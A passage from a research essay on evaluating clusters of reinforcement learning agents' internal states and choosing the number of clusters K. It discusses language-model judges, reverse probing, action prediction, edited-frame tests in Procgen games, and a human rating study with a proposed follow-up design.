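Human viewers are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models for these tests. The evidence so far comes mostly from lists of words. *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that the models' judgments matched human judgments more closely than earlier automatic scores did. The models were better at rating how well a set of words belongs together than at finding an intruder. They could also guide users toward a reasonable number of topics, which is the closest this literature comes to using a judge to help choose K.

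The choice of task may matter less for people. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) cites earlier work in which direct ratings of coherence correlated strongly with success at finding intruders.

The judge should itself be tested. *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) has a language model rate topics on a three-point scale and list any words that don't fit. It then adds words that certainly don't fit and counts how many the model lists. With an agent's clusters, a researcher could also swap two descriptions and check that the ratings fall. If they don't, the judge is responding to how sensible a description sounds. The same language model shouldn't both write the descriptions and judge them, because it may well miss the same things in a clip both times. Good results on word lists don't guarantee good results on clips of a rabbit in a cave, so before the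 judge replaces human raters, it should agree with them on a sample of those clips.

### Predicting the cluster from human concepts

The tests with viewers look at a few dozen clips per cluster. If a computer can label every frame with concepts that people use, it can check all of them. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, did this for networks trained on images:

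1. Divide the representations into clusters with k-means.
2. Label each image with many concepts at once, such as objects, scenes, materials and colours. Most labels came from other networks trained to recognise these things.
3. Train a simple linear model to predict the cluster from the concepts.
4. Test the predictions on images that the linear model hasn't seen.

Probes usually predict one concept at a time from the representation. A reverse probe predicts the cluster from the concepts, which helps when a cluster stands for a combination of them. For example, a network may have a distinct cluster for red squares but no simple direction for "red". A probe for "red" would then fail, while a reverse probe given both "red" and "square" would easily predict the cluster.

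The score is the mutual information between concepts and clusters,

$$I=H(\text{cluster})-H(\text{cluster}\mid\text{concepts}),$$

where the linear model's prediction error on new images provides an estimate of the last term. The estimate is cautious, since a better model could only lower the remaining uncertainty. With 1,000 clusters, the linear model named the exact cluster for about 60% of images for one of the best networks of a standard size, and for 34% for an early version of the same method.

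The most useful result for choosing K concerns pairs of clusters that the linear model confused. Two clusters both consisted of images labelled "hockey puck", so the labels alone couldn't separate them. Laina and colleagues removed much of the confusion by adding concepts such as "person" and "sports equipment", so the split had a meaning that the original labels didn't capture. For an agent, the concepts could be game variables such as the ball's position or the height of the next ledge. If no variable can separate two clusters, they are candidates for merging, though the researcher may just have left out the right variable.

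The overall score can't choose K. Mutual information rises with the number of clusters, and Laina and colleagues advise fixing K when comparing networks. Other versions of the score disagree about the direction. These are the results for one network on photographs of places:

| K | Normalised information | Adjusted for chance | Exact cluster predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.581 | 0.556 | 46% |
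| 1,000 | 0.583 | 0.509 | 40% |

Going from 500 to 1,000 clusters seems to make little difference in one column and worsen results in the other two. But the ranking of networks stayed mostly the same from 1,000 to 3,000 clusters, so conclusions about which network is easier to interpret don't depend on the exact K.

Predictions also got much worse on unfamiliar images. Without the human category labels, the linear model for one network predicted the right cluster for 47% of ordinary test images but only 20% of images from a deliberately difficult collection. For an agent, it would be wise to hold out entire levels from the linear model's training data, preferably including some with scenery that doesn't appear in that data.

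### Does the agent act on the difference?

An agent may treat two clusters alike even if viewers can tell them apart and a concept predicts which is which. To find out, a researcher can predict the agent's next move from the cluster alone on held-out episodes, then merge the two clusters, predict again, and compare the results.

Suppose two clusters are equally common, and the agent jumps in 90% of the states in one and 10% in the other. Knowing the cluster leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent will jump, and merging the clusters raises this to 1 bit. If the agent jumps in 90% of the states in both, merging them doesn't increase the uncertainty. Ninja's two high-jump clusters, 4 and 6, need this check.

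Agents often repeat the same move for many steps, so predicting that the agent will repeat its last move can be more accurate than predicting from any clustering. Comparing the two methods is more informative at the steps where the agent changes its move. Splitting clusters can only improve predictions on the original data, and it may keep improving them on new episodes well past the point where anyone could describe the clusters. Action prediction is therefore better for deciding whether to keep a particular boundary between two clusters than for setting K. Clusters that share a move aren't always duplicates, because the agent may expect different rewards in them.

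A correlation between clusters and moves doesn't show that the cluster itself affects the move. It could in Zhang and colleagues' design, because the network adds the cluster's index, as a plain number, to every entry of the representation. One could test this by holding the representation fixed, changing the index, and seeing whether the agent chooses a different move, but they don't report doing so. The result would be hard to interpret, because changing the index from 0 to 7 adds 7 to every entry, and a shift that large might disrupt the network whatever the clusters mean.

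Changing the picture is more natural, and it also tests the description. Zhang and colleagues did this once, in Jumper, where a radar in the corner of the screen points toward the carrot and a bar shows how far away it is. Cluster 4 was described as "touching the carrot below", but some of its frames contained no carrot. They suspected that the clusters depended on the radar and the bar, so they removed the carrot from a frame in cluster 4 that had one, and the frame stayed in that cluster.

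They concluded that the clusters follow the radar, not the carrot. If so, the description fits the clips but gives the wrong cause, and anyone who relied on it would expect the agent to react to carrots. They found something similar in Ninja without editing anything. One frame from cluster 7, described as "touches the mushroom", had a wall on the right but no mushroom, and the agent kept moving along the ledge. The wall seems to have triggered the behaviour.

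A single edited frame is thin evidence, though. It shows that this frame didn't need its carrot to stay in cluster 4, but it doesn't show that the radar put it there. A fuller test would use a few hundred frames and several edits:

- remove the carrot and leave the radar alone;
- turn the radar and leave the carrot alone;
- erase a patch of cave wall as big as the carrot, as a control.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, only the second edit should change the cluster often.

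Whether an edit moves a frame to a different cluster also depends on K. No edit could do so with one cluster, but almost any edit might with 100, because every frame would be close to a border. Staying in cluster 4 at K = 8 is therefore weaker evidence that removing the carrot had little effect than it would be at K = 12. The frame could have moved a long way on the map without leaving a large cluster. Reporting how far the frame moved, and whether the agent's action changed, would make the result much less dependent on K.

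### Fifteen people rated eight clusters

Zhang and colleagues also asked people. They paid 15 evaluators $15 each to watch clips grouped by cluster and say how far they agreed with three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Everyone rated two of the three games, so each game had ten raters. These are the mean scores:

| Statement, shortened | Jumper | FruitBot | Ninja |
|---|---|---|---|
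| The clips in a cluster show the same skill | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| The clips match the description | 4.36 | 4.16 | 4.20 |
| The skills help in understanding the game and the agent's decisions | 4.50 | 4.10 | 4.20 |

People outside the research team found the 8 clusters sensible, but they didn't rate the versions with 4 or 12. Their ratings therefore can't show that 8 is better than either.

The ratings also have trouble detecting important faults. Jumper got the highest mean for matching descriptions, but the carrot experiment suggests that at least one of its descriptions names the wrong thing. Raters can only judge what is on the screen, where the carrot and the radar nearly always agree.

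An average over clusters can hide a bad one. If seven clusters in Ninja each scored 4.5 and the one with two meanings scored 2, the mean would be 4.19, almost the same as the 4.20 in the table. There's no sign that this happened, but the published averages can't rule it out.

Splitting a good cluster into two identical halves wouldn't lower the first two scores, since both halves would still show one skill and match the same description. So a version with 100 clusters might have scored very well. Raters also saw each description next to the clips it was meant to fit, with no wrong description for comparison, and people tend to agree with a description that sounds reasonable.

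### The same clips at K = 4, 8 and 12

Settling the Jumper question would not require an especially large study. Researchers should cluster the recorded states of the single agent proposed earlier, whose representations no codebook has influenced, at each K. One group of people should then write descriptions of the clusters using half the levels, and another group should test those descriptions on the other half.

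Hiding K from the raters takes some care. If each clip lasts as long as the agent stays in one cluster, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, clips will be shorter at K = 12 and raters may notice. They would be short anyway, since the trained Jumper agent stayed in a cluster for only 4.5 steps on average. It's better to cut all clips to the same length before clustering, play them slowly, and assign each to the cluster of its middle frame. Every clip then appears in all three versions, and only its grouping changes. Each describer should get the same number of clusters, perhaps four, whatever the K, so that the count doesn't reveal it.

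Raters would then do three tasks in mixed order:

1. See two clips from one cluster, or from two distant ones, and say whether the agent is doing the same thing.
2. See examples from a cluster and two new clips, one of them from its nearest neighbour, and pick the one that belongs.
3. See a new clip with two descriptions, its own cluster's and the neighbour's, and pick the one that fits.

The first task detects mixing and the second detects fragmentation. The third tests whether the descriptions convey the differences between clusters. If Zhang and colleagues are right, K = 4 will do badly on the first task, K = 12 on the second, and K = 8 reasonably well on both. If people can distinguish the 12 clusters using examples but not using descriptions, the clusters are distinct but poorly described.

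It takes about 30 answers to distinguish a true accuracy of 75% from guessing between two options. The three versions have 24 clusters, so at 30 answers per cluster the second task needs about 720 answers, or 36 people giving 20 each. That is a minimum, because answers from the same person aren't independent. The test should also include clusters made by cutting the recording into arbitrary stretches, as a control. The same procedure should be repeated on two or three retrained agents. If K = 8 beats K = 12 for one agent and loses for the next, the difference between them is smaller than the difference between training runs.

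### What a paper should report about its K

- what the clusters are for, and whether the researchers decided this before they saw them
- every K they tried, and the rule or setting that picked the winner
- how many states and episodes they recorded, and what they did to the representations before clustering
- how well the clusters agreed across held-out episodes, random seeds and retrained agents, next to the same figures for a structureless recording
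- results for each cluster on new clips, including comparisons with its nearest neighbour
- the clusters that nobody could describe
- what happened to the main conclusion at about half and twice the chosen K
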